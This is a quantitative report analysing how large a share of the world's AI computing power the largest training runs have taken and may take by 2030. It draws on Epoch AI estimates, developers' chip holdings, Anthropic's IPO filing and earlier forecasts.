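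Developers could respond by training larger models on the same data, which is less efficient, or by generating synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. If the compute used to generate the data doesn't count as part of the training run, generating it would roughly halve the compute left for the run.

Bandwidth matters only for large distributed runs. The low end of the bandwidth limit's range, 3e29 FLOP, is slightly more than a run could reach with 26% of 30 GW, but less than the 4.3e29 FLOP it could reach with 26% of 50 GW. Latency is a more distant limit, because reaching even 3e30 FLOP in 4.3 months would take 87% of the projected world stock.

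### How much of the uncertainty comes from the share

The size of a run is the product of its inputs, so squaring the logarithm of each input's high-to-low ratio gives a rough comparison of how much each adds to the total variance. This assumes that the inputs are independent and have similarly shaped distributions. The table below compares three inputs to Epoch AI's chip projection, first with Epoch's own interval for the share and then with a range of 0.5% to 40%.

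| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Squared logarithm | Part of the total, share of 16% to 40% | Part of the total, share of 0.5% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, Epoch AI's interval | 16% to 40% | 2.5 | 0.84 | 9% | – |
| Share, wider range | 0.5% to 40% | 80 | 19.2 | – | 68% |
| Run length | 2 to 9 months | 4.5 | 2.3 | 23% | 8% |
| Growth in chip production | 30% to 100% a year for six years | 13 | 6.7 | 68% | 24% |

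Growth in chip production accounts for most of the spread in projected 2030 training compute, and the share accounts for less than a tenth, when the share varies within Epoch AI's interval. The share becomes by far the largest source of uncertainty when it varies over the wider range.

The calculation leaves out utilisation and improvements in chip performance. It also treats growth in production as growth in the stock, although the stock includes chips made in earlier years, when production was lower. Adding up yearly production instead narrows the 13-fold range to about tenfold and raises the share's contribution to 10%. Epoch AI's published ranges for the chips and the power available to one run each span about 20-fold. Similarly, a 2.5-fold uncertainty in the share would explain about 9% of either spread.

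The narrow range suits Epoch AI's question of how large a training run is possible. A forecast of the largest run that will actually happen needs the wide range, because a company might choose to use only 0.5% of the world's chips.

### Inputs that move together

The comparison above treats the inputs as independent, but some are probably correlated. Epoch AI's model includes correlations between nine pairs of inputs, none of which involves the share.

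Epoch AI's correlation of 0.5 between run length and the growth of chip production is puzzling. Its reason is that developers will train for longer if chips are scarce, but chips are scarce when production grows slowly, which implies a negative correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the three inputs in the table give about a 40-fold range of run sizes, and the share accounts for 6% of the spread. With −0.5, the range is 11-fold and the share accounts for 14%. Epoch AI's published range of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP is 50-fold, which is closer to the result with the positive correlation.

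The share may well fall as the industry grows. If the world has more chips in 2030 because many more companies are buying them, each company's share will be smaller, and the largest run will grow less than the total stock of chips. If the share ranges from 0.5% to 40%, a correlation of −0.5 between the share and the growth of chip production narrows the range of run sizes from about 200-fold to about 60-fold. Multiplying the largest plausible stock by the largest plausible share would therefore exaggerate the top of the range.

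There are also reasons to expect the stock and the share to rise or fall together. A single leader could be responsible for much of the industry's growth, and its share would then rise with the stock. The training fraction may also depend on growth. EPRI expects training to shrink relative to inference if growth in training slows, so a chip shortage could reduce both the stock and the fraction of it that developers use for training.

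A longer training run needs fewer chips to reach the same amount of compute, so it can take a smaller share of AI spending. A low share therefore doesn't always mean that the developer wanted to use less compute.

### Epoch AI's scenarios for investment

Epoch AI's projection of how many models will exceed various compute thresholds starts with the cost of the hardware for the largest run, rather than multiplying a total by a share. It varies that cost between three scenarios, and counts a base model and its later post-trained versions as one model.

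| Scenario for 2030 | Hardware for the largest run | Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | Largest run, in FLOP (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 5e28 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 3e29 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 1.5e30 |

The calculated sizes use the middle of Epoch AI's other assumptions: about $34,000 per H100 in 2023, including servers and networking, 30% more computing power per dollar each year, and a run of about six months. Epoch AI keeps its assumptions about price and run length the same in all three scenarios, so compute rises in proportion to investment. The aggressive run is 33 times the size of the conservative one, equivalent to about two and a half years of fourfold growth. (Epoch AI's text describes the uncertainty in investment as about 300-fold, which doesn't match its own scenarios.)

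In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress discourages them from building much larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. Epoch AI acknowledges that its model ignores the possibility that heavy investment could also lead to better chips or shorter runs.

The 33-fold range combines uncertainty about the share with uncertainty about total spending. If AI capex in 2030 were still $1 trillion, the three clusters would have cluster ratios of 3%, 20% and 100%. The aggressive scenario therefore also requires total spending to grow a great deal.

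Epoch AI checked the scenarios by adding up the compute of every model it expected developers to train. An earlier version assigned $300 billion to the largest run in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but training all the models would have needed an implausible amount of power. Epoch AI therefore reduced the two figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion.

For the median scenario, the same check implies that the largest run has a year share of about 10%. All training together uses about five times as much compute as that run and needs about 50 GW throughout the year, out of roughly 100 GW for all AI. If the largest run lasts six months, its run share is about 20%, not far below the 26% in the 2024 report.

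In the aggressive scenario, training needs about 700 GW, 14 times as much as in the median scenario, while the largest run is only five times larger. The largest run's year share falls to about 7%, even if training takes all of the AI industry's power. The share is smaller in this larger industry because Epoch AI chose to put 56 models near the frontier instead of 11. With fewer competitors in an industry of the same size, the largest run could take a much bigger share.

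## What share have the largest training runs taken since 2024?

The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it used about 5e26 FLOP. That is roughly 0.5% of what the world's AI chips could have computed in 2025. The 26% share in Epoch AI's 2024 report equals 9% of a year's computing if the run lasts 4.3 months, or 13% if it lasts six.

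The result for Grok 4 depends on how many chips were running. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but data centres need time to install them. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The stock tripled during the year, so the 2025 average was about 10 million or 7 million, respectively. At the 16-bit rate and 40% utilisation, those chips could deliver 1.2e29 or 9e28 FLOP in a year, which makes Grok 4's year share 0.4% or 0.5%. Using the much smaller stock of January 2025 would raise the share to between 0.7% and 1%.

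The 5e26 FLOP probably includes reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes most of its figures from Epoch AI's database of models and defines a model's training compute as pre-training plus post-training.

The training run's share is harder to calculate because it depends on how long xAI trained the model. The table below uses an average of 10 million chips worldwide and Epoch AI's estimate that SpaceXAI had 615,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

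| Length of the run | Chips needed, in H100e | Run share | Relative to SpaceXAI's chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 240,000 | 2.5% | 39% |
| 3 months | 160,000 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 6 months | 80,000 | 0.8% | 13% |

The two-month row agrees with the 2.5% in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which also assumes that frontier runs last about two months. xAI had fewer chips while training Grok 4 than in December, so the percentages in the last column are too low. If the run was short, xAI may have put most of its chips into one model. Grok 4's share of the world's chips would still have been small, because xAI had few of them.

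Grok 4 was ahead of the historical trend in training compute despite taking a small share of AI spending. It used about 5e26 FLOP, three times the 1.6e26 FLOP or so that the trend line in Epoch AI's 2024 report gave for mid-2025. The line passed 5e26 FLOP around May 2026, so if nobody has trained a larger model since Grok 4, the largest run is now behind the trend.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-0 finishes training in May 2025 and uses 1e27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. Agent-1 uses 4e27 FLOP by February 2026, eight times as much as Grok 4.

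Epoch AI's 2024 report also estimated that the H100s shipped in 2024 could support a run of 6e27 FLOP if one developer trained on about a quarter of them. Grok 4 reached a twelfth of that. At the 8-bit rate and 40% utilisation, 6e27 FLOP takes about 475,000 H100e for six months. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's documentation gives medians of 420,000 for Google DeepMind and 209,000 for Anthropic. On those estimates, none of the three could have done the run in six months even if it had stopped everything else. (DeepMind's range is wide enough, at 214,000 to 775,000, that it might have managed.)

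### Could there be a larger run that nobody has published?

Developers have quite possibly carried out larger training runs than the largest known ones. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and the leading models of 2026 have no published training compute. The record of the largest runs may therefore reflect what developers disclose more than what they train.

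Published estimates of training compute vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP but grades the figure as speculative. It inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold spread.

Epoch AI's list is also in some tension with the AI Futures Project's guess, in early 2026, that no run had used more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If both are right, and both count runs the same way, GPT-4.5 used at least 5e26 FLOP. That looks a bit high given what OpenAI seems to have spent. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs of 2024, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $500 million pays for 3.6e26 FLOP.

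One way to allow for secret runs is to assume that the largest run has kept growing since Grok 4 at Epoch AI's historical rate of 4 to 5 times a year. It would then have reached about 3e27 to 4e27 FLOP by October 2026. If the world's stock of chips triples again in 2026, it could deliver roughly 3e29 to 4e29 FLOP over the year, so this run would have a year share of about 1%. The gap with the 2024 report would shrink to around tenfold.

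Only a very large undisclosed run could close the gap completely. A year share of 9% in 2026 would require a run of at least 2.5e28 FLOP, 50 times the size of Grok 4's. That is more than the 2.2e28 FLOP that all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would deliver in a full year.

Epoch AI's 26% is an upper limit for 2030, not a prediction, so these data don't refute it. They are a much fairer test of AI 2027, because Dean was forecasting what a leading company would train.

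### How much of the world's compute does one developer have?

Epoch AI's 2024 report put the leading company's share of the world's AI chips at 33%. At the end of 2025, the developer with the most compute probably had 10% to 15%.

The table below divides Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for five developers by the two estimates of the operating stock.

| Developer | Chips in use, in H100e | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
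|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the total. In May, Epoch AI concluded that the five together probably had less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics.

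The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and then to 1.9 GW during 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e, only 6% lower.

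Anthropic's figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of capacity, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that it pays less per chip because it uses a lot of Amazon's and Google's hardware.

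DeepMind is the most important test of the 33% figure, because that figure was Google's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of that in its own TPUs. But Google's finance chief says about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, mostly to run Gemini for business customers, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. Together these come to 46% of Google's operating chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. At the top of that range, and with the smaller estimate of the world's stock, DeepMind would have 21% of the stock, just inside the 20% to 50% range that Epoch AI allowed for in 2024.

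The 33% may have been too high even as a share of ownership. The same documentation puts Google's chips at 1.36 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. If the world total tripled to 20 million over the following year, it was about 6.7 million at the end of 2024, and Google owned about 20% of it. Dean's forecast for that date was 21%.

Dean's figures for users' shares of the world total have also held up well. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI's later estimates imply 6% to 7% for OpenAI (Dean had 5%), 6% to 8% for DeepMind (6%) and 3% to 4% for Anthropic (4%). For the period from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean expected the leader to have 9%, rising to 14% over the following year. OpenAI's 11% to 15% is higher than that 9%, but much of the difference comes from the world total used. Measured against Dean's total of 18 million chips for the end of 2025, OpenAI had just under 10%.

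Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) warns that many of these estimates involve guesswork, particularly for DeepMind and Meta. The estimates also depend on which chips are counted as a developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that could increase OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Epoch AI excludes this hardware, which is the right choice for estimating training runs because OpenAI doesn't control those chips and may not be able to move them to research.

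### How much of a developer's compute goes into final runs?

Denain and Wu find that final training runs, which produce released models, account for a small part of three developers' spending on compute for research and development (R&D).

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
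| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their R&D compute costs. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for training before it releases the result. They then converted the training compute of those models into dollars:

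**Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

A model that takes 1e25 FLOP to train on Nvidia H800s, which have a peak rate of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $22 million. Denain and Wu varied the price between $1.50 and $3.00 and the pre-training utilisation between 15% and 35%, and drew 50,000 combinations to get a range of results. They used lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, but the range is 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost of that stage, so the choice of range could matter for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

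MiniMax's 22.6% is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the spending total still includes research on video. The period that the spending covers is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, almost the same amount that Denain and Wu give for four quarters. If the shorter period is correct, MiniMax spent more than that over a full year, and its share is below 22.6%.

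Developers behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit it. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

Their percentages also measure money instead of computation. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments, which lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If utilisation is twice as high in final runs as in experiments, a final run that takes 10% of the spending performs about 18% of the FLOP.

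### Why is 10% so far from 40% and 80%?

The three numbers measure different things. OpenAI's 9.6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, and the $500 million for final runs was about 7% of that.

Dean's 40% is a share of all the company's compute, and it covers pre-training and reinforcement learning for both released and unreleased models. Denain and Wu's 7% also covers both stages, but only for released models. They group unreleased models with experiments and synthetic data. This must account for some of the difference, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training it did on models it never released.

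Dean also thinks the main run was more expensive. He attributes 650,000 chip-months to it, which would cost about $950 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is nearly double what Denain and Wu estimate for all of the year's final runs, but still only 14% of the cloud bill.

Epoch AI's 80% is closest to the share of compute that doesn't serve customers. Several developers have come near that level.

| Developer | Compute not used to serve customers | Final runs, as a share of all compute |
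|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | – |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | 18% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 12% |

The last column multiplies Denain and Wu's percentages by the share of spending on R&D. The periods for MiniMax and Z.ai don't match exactly. The 2024 report's 80% is too high mainly because it assigns all the compute not used for customers to a single run. The report wasn't very wrong about how companies divide compute between customers and everything else.

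Timing explains another part of the gap, because a company can devote a large part of its chips to a model for a short time and still spend most of its yearly budget on other things. OpenAI's 7% is an average over the year, while Epoch AI's 80% applies only during the run. If the whole $500 million had gone into one two-month run, that run would have occupied about 42% of OpenAI's average capacity, or 21% if it had lasted four months.

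Putting both on a yearly basis shows where the difference between the 2024 assumption and OpenAI's actual runs comes from.

| | Epoch AI's 2024 assumption, six-month run | OpenAI's final runs in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer share | 33% | 6% to 7% |
| Part of the developer's yearly compute | 40% | 7% |
| Year share | 13% | 0.4% to 0.5% |

OpenAI had about a fifth of the assumed share of the world's chips and put about a sixth of the assumed share of its compute into final runs. Together, these differences reduce the year share by a factor of 25 to 30. The result is close to Grok 4's year share, although it is for a different company and an earlier year and is based on spending instead of FLOP. OpenAI's figure is slightly high for this comparison because it covers all of the company's final runs instead of one.

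### What do Anthropic's accounts add?

Anthropic has now published more about its compute costs than any other leading American developer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated 26 October 2026, is the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

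| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are the outlet's estimates. They imply that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. The 2026 share could have been no higher than 73%, because the rest of the spending went to serving paying customers.

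Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate training's share at 60% for all of 2025. The reports gave training spending as $4.1 billion, and Epoch AI calculated inference spending of $2.7 billion from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. The 60% estimate falls between the two half-year figures.

Anthropic spends little on customers even though it says they want more compute than it has available, so every chip it keeps for research could have earned revenue instead. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split, and Tom's Hardware found no breakdown between training and research. "Internal use" also includes the inference from running Claude for Anthropic's own staff.

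If Anthropic put 10% to 23% of the $5.93 billion into final training runs, like the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, then as a rough guess it spent $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on them in six months. At $2 per H100e-hour and 40% utilisation, that pays for 4e26 to 1e27 FLOP. Anthropic could therefore have trained a model as large as Grok 4 in the first half of 2026 without giving final runs an unusual share of its budget, though it could also have spent the money on several smaller models.

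OpenAI may take longer to provide similar detail. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has pushed its listing to next year. Some of the company's audited results for 2025 have reached the press. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the headline figures as $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, but these totals don't separate out spending on individual training runs.

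### Has total spending kept up with the forecasts?

Spending on AI has grown faster than either Situational Awareness or AI 2027 projected. Epoch AI expects AI capex to reach an annual rate of $1 trillion. If it reaches that rate only in December 2026, after growing 70% over the year, the 2026 total will be about $780 billion.

| | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
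| AI capex in 2025 | $270 billion | $400 billion | $370 to $590 billion |
| AI capex in 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion | $780 billion to $1 trillion |
| New chips in 2024, in H100e | 5 to 10 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| New chips in 2025, in H100e | – | 11 million | 13 million |

Situational Awareness has no entry for 2025, so the $270 billion is based on steady growth between 2024 and 2026. The lowest of the later estimates for 2025 is Bloomberg Intelligence's $371 billion. The highest is $1 trillion divided by 1.7, the growth in capex that Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud companies. The chip figures are based on Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the tripling of the stock that year, and Epoch AI's estimate that additions were 2.7 times as large as in 2024.

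Capex in 2026 will be roughly 1.6 to 2 times the figure in Aschenbrenner's table and 1.3 to 1.7 times the figure in Dean's. The industry may also reach $1 trillion a year in 2026, a year earlier than Aschenbrenner projected. Dean's chip counts were close, though slightly low for 2025.

The forecasts were therefore much more accurate for the industry's total than for the largest run. The total is slightly larger than Dean projected and the largest known run is smaller, and both differences make the run's share lower than he projected.

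Situational Awareness predicted the size of clusters rather than training runs, and these predictions have been more accurate. It projected that the largest cluster in 2026 would have the computing power of 1 million H100s, draw 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 GW and a capital cost of $35 billion.

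That cost is 3.5% to 4.5% of AI capex in 2026, compared with the 5.5% calculated from Aschenbrenner's figures. This overstates the share, since Amazon spread the cost over more than one year. The site cost $50,000 per H100e, the same price that Aschenbrenner's estimate for the GPT-4 cluster implies, although his table assumes that the price would have fallen substantially by now.

Epoch AI knows of no training run that would have filled this data centre. If Anthropic used all of it to train one model for two months, the run would reach about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times Grok 4's total, assuming the 16-bit rate and 40% utilisation. It would occupy 2% to 3% of the world's operating chips, about the same share as Grok 4's run if that also lasted two months.

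## Is the share likely to rise or fall by 2030?

The share will probably rise from the roughly 0.5% of a year's computing that Grok 4 used, mainly because the leading developers are gaining chips faster than the rest of the world. Whether it approaches 26% depends more on how they use those chips. Inference and research compete with the largest run for compute, and developers have little reason to let a run last much longer than nine months.

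### How long can the leaders outgrow the industry?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. In what it called a naive illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five.

The arithmetic is right. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in ln(2) / ln(4/3), or 2.4 years, and quadruples in 4.8 years. The table below adds two other pairs of growth rates.

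| Yearly growth: the two leaders, the world | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, 3x (Epoch AI's illustration) | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |
| 4x, 2.5x | 20% | 32% | 51% | 82% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3x, 2.5x | 20% | 24% | 29% | 35% | 41% | 50% |

These shares are for two developers combined, so in the top row each would have about 42% in 2030 if they are the same size. If four or five developers were growing this fast, they would run out of room to grow sooner, and none would reach such a large share.

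The growth rates in the illustration can't last until 2030, because tripling every year would turn 20 million H100e into almost 5 billion. At the efficiency Epoch AI expected of 2030 chips in its 2024 report, that much compute would draw about 2,000 GW, roughly 20 times the AI power that Epoch AI and EPRI consider plausible. But the shares depend only on the ratio between the two growth rates, so they would be the same if the leaders and the world both slowed in proportion.

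OpenAI's own plans imply a smaller advantage. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW. Reaching that from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would mean growth of 2.5x a year. When OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year, its computing power quadrupled. At that ratio, 2.5x growth in power capacity would mean about 3.3x growth in computing power. If the world's stock grows 2.5x to 3x a year, OpenAI's share would rise from 11–15% at the end of 2025 to 14–27% two years later. Dean's forecast of 20% for the leading company is in the middle of that range.

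Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Spending is an imperfect measure of the number of chips, because chips get cheaper for the same performance, while rental prices can rise, as they did by about 30% in early 2026.

Revenue pays for much of this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's had more than tripled in one quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth.

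However, Anthropic reportedly plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026). Tom's Hardware puts the company's chip contracts at roughly $800 billion, presumably because it counts different commitments. It estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue.

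A developer can also increase its share without anyone making more chips. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year, which raises Anthropic's share and lowers a rival's. Developers can make only a limited number of these deals, because other customers have already reserved much of the world's capacity in long-term contracts. Google DeepMind and Meta are also trying to catch up, and demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, takes up chips that OpenAI and Anthropic don't control.

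### What happens when there is no more headroom?

Once a few developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Further growth then has to come from more capital spending, which is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output.

Epoch AI says that keeping up 4x growth would then require capex to more than double every year. With chips giving 30% more computing power per dollar each year, capex would have to grow 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1x, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, which is about a quarter of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

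The companies paying for most data centres have little spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow to spend more, but lenders will want evidence that the investment pays.

The stock of compute would keep growing even if capex stayed flat. Suppose a year's purchases make up 60% of the stock and spending then stops growing. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year and no chips are retired, the stock would grow by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. The leaders' training runs could keep growing at those rates without taking a larger share of the stock.

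Building more capacity also takes longer as investment grows. Another Epoch AI analysis estimates the lead time, from planning an AI project to deploying the resulting model, at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
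| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow down each round of investment. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 if compute kept growing 2.2x a year, the rate Epoch attributes to OpenAI, but around 2035 with the added delays.

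The delay may be smaller than that. Epoch AI itself says that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and xAI built Colossus in 122 days, whereas most projects of that size take one to two years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending has also grown faster than 2.2x a year since then. But a new chip factory that takes four or five years to build can supply chips for a 2030 run only if construction starts by about 2026.

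### Can developers move more compute into training?

According to Epoch AI's lead-time analysis, a developer whose total compute grows more slowly can still scale its training runs by 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger fraction of that compute.

If total compute grows 2.2x a year, raising the training fraction can sustain 5x annual growth in training compute only briefly, because the fraction must rise by a factor of 2.3 each year. Starting at 20%, it would be 45% after one year and just over 100% after two. If total compute grew 4x a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the fraction would need to rise by a factor of only 1.25 each year, and would go from 20% to 61% in five years.

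The public record doesn't show such a shift so far, since Grok 4 is still the largest known run. Unless larger runs have stayed secret, developers have chosen to use their new chips for other work.

Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so only the other half was available for the largest training run, experiments, smaller models and synthetic data.

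Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) suggests that the pressure from inference will increase. It calculates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce 20 billion output tokens per second when running a large open model on fairly short requests. For the very long requests typical of AI agents, they could produce only 500 million. Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, so capacity is ample for short requests but may be too small for long ones.

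In that analysis, demand grows about 10x a year and the capacity to meet it grows 3.4x. If both trends continued, inference would need almost three times its current share of the world's chips after one year. That's impossible if it already has around half, so prices would have to rise or users would have to switch to smaller models. Higher prices would give developers a stronger reason to move chips from training to inference. The demand figures are rough, though, and some of the growth comes from people using smaller, cheaper models that need less computation per token.

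More recent figures are somewhat better for training. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6x in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6x. The same amount of computing power could therefore handle about 77% more agentic work than a year earlier. This measures what the chips could serve, not what people used. If demand had also grown 4.6x, developers could have met it without taking any chips from training. If it had grown 10x, they would have had to more than double the fraction of computing power used for inference.

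Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer whose inference spending has not crowded out other uses of compute. The share of its compute spending that served paying customers fell to at most 27% in the first half of 2026, even though revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. Tom's Hardware calculates that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also says that the cost per task is about 40% lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A developer that earns more from each chip can increase its revenue while keeping most of its chips for research.

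Those chips don't necessarily go to the largest run, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay. That rate can't last long, since it would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year. But coding-agent use is a form of inference, and here it competes with training within the research budget, as experiments do in Dean's forecast.

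A large rise in the training fraction looks unlikely. More efficient inference could free some chips for training, but automated researchers and their experiments could just as easily use them.

### How long can one run last?

A longer run takes a larger share of the year's AI spending even if it uses no more chips. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

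Epoch AI expects this to end because waiting has advantages. A developer that starts a run later can use better chips and better algorithms, and beyond a certain length these are worth more than the extra training time. If the model has to be ready by a fixed date, what a run of length L achieves is proportional to

**L × e^(−gL)**

where g is the combined rate of progress in chips and algorithms. This is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and that computing power per dollar improves 1.35x, so g is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or 1.40 a year. The best length is then 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months. Its confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

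The limit is soft. By the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves only 6% less than an 8.6-month one, so the year-long training of Agent-2 in AI 2027 wouldn't be very wasteful. A three-month run achieves about two thirds as much as the 8.6-month run. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best length, to 4.6 months if the rate rose to 10x a year.

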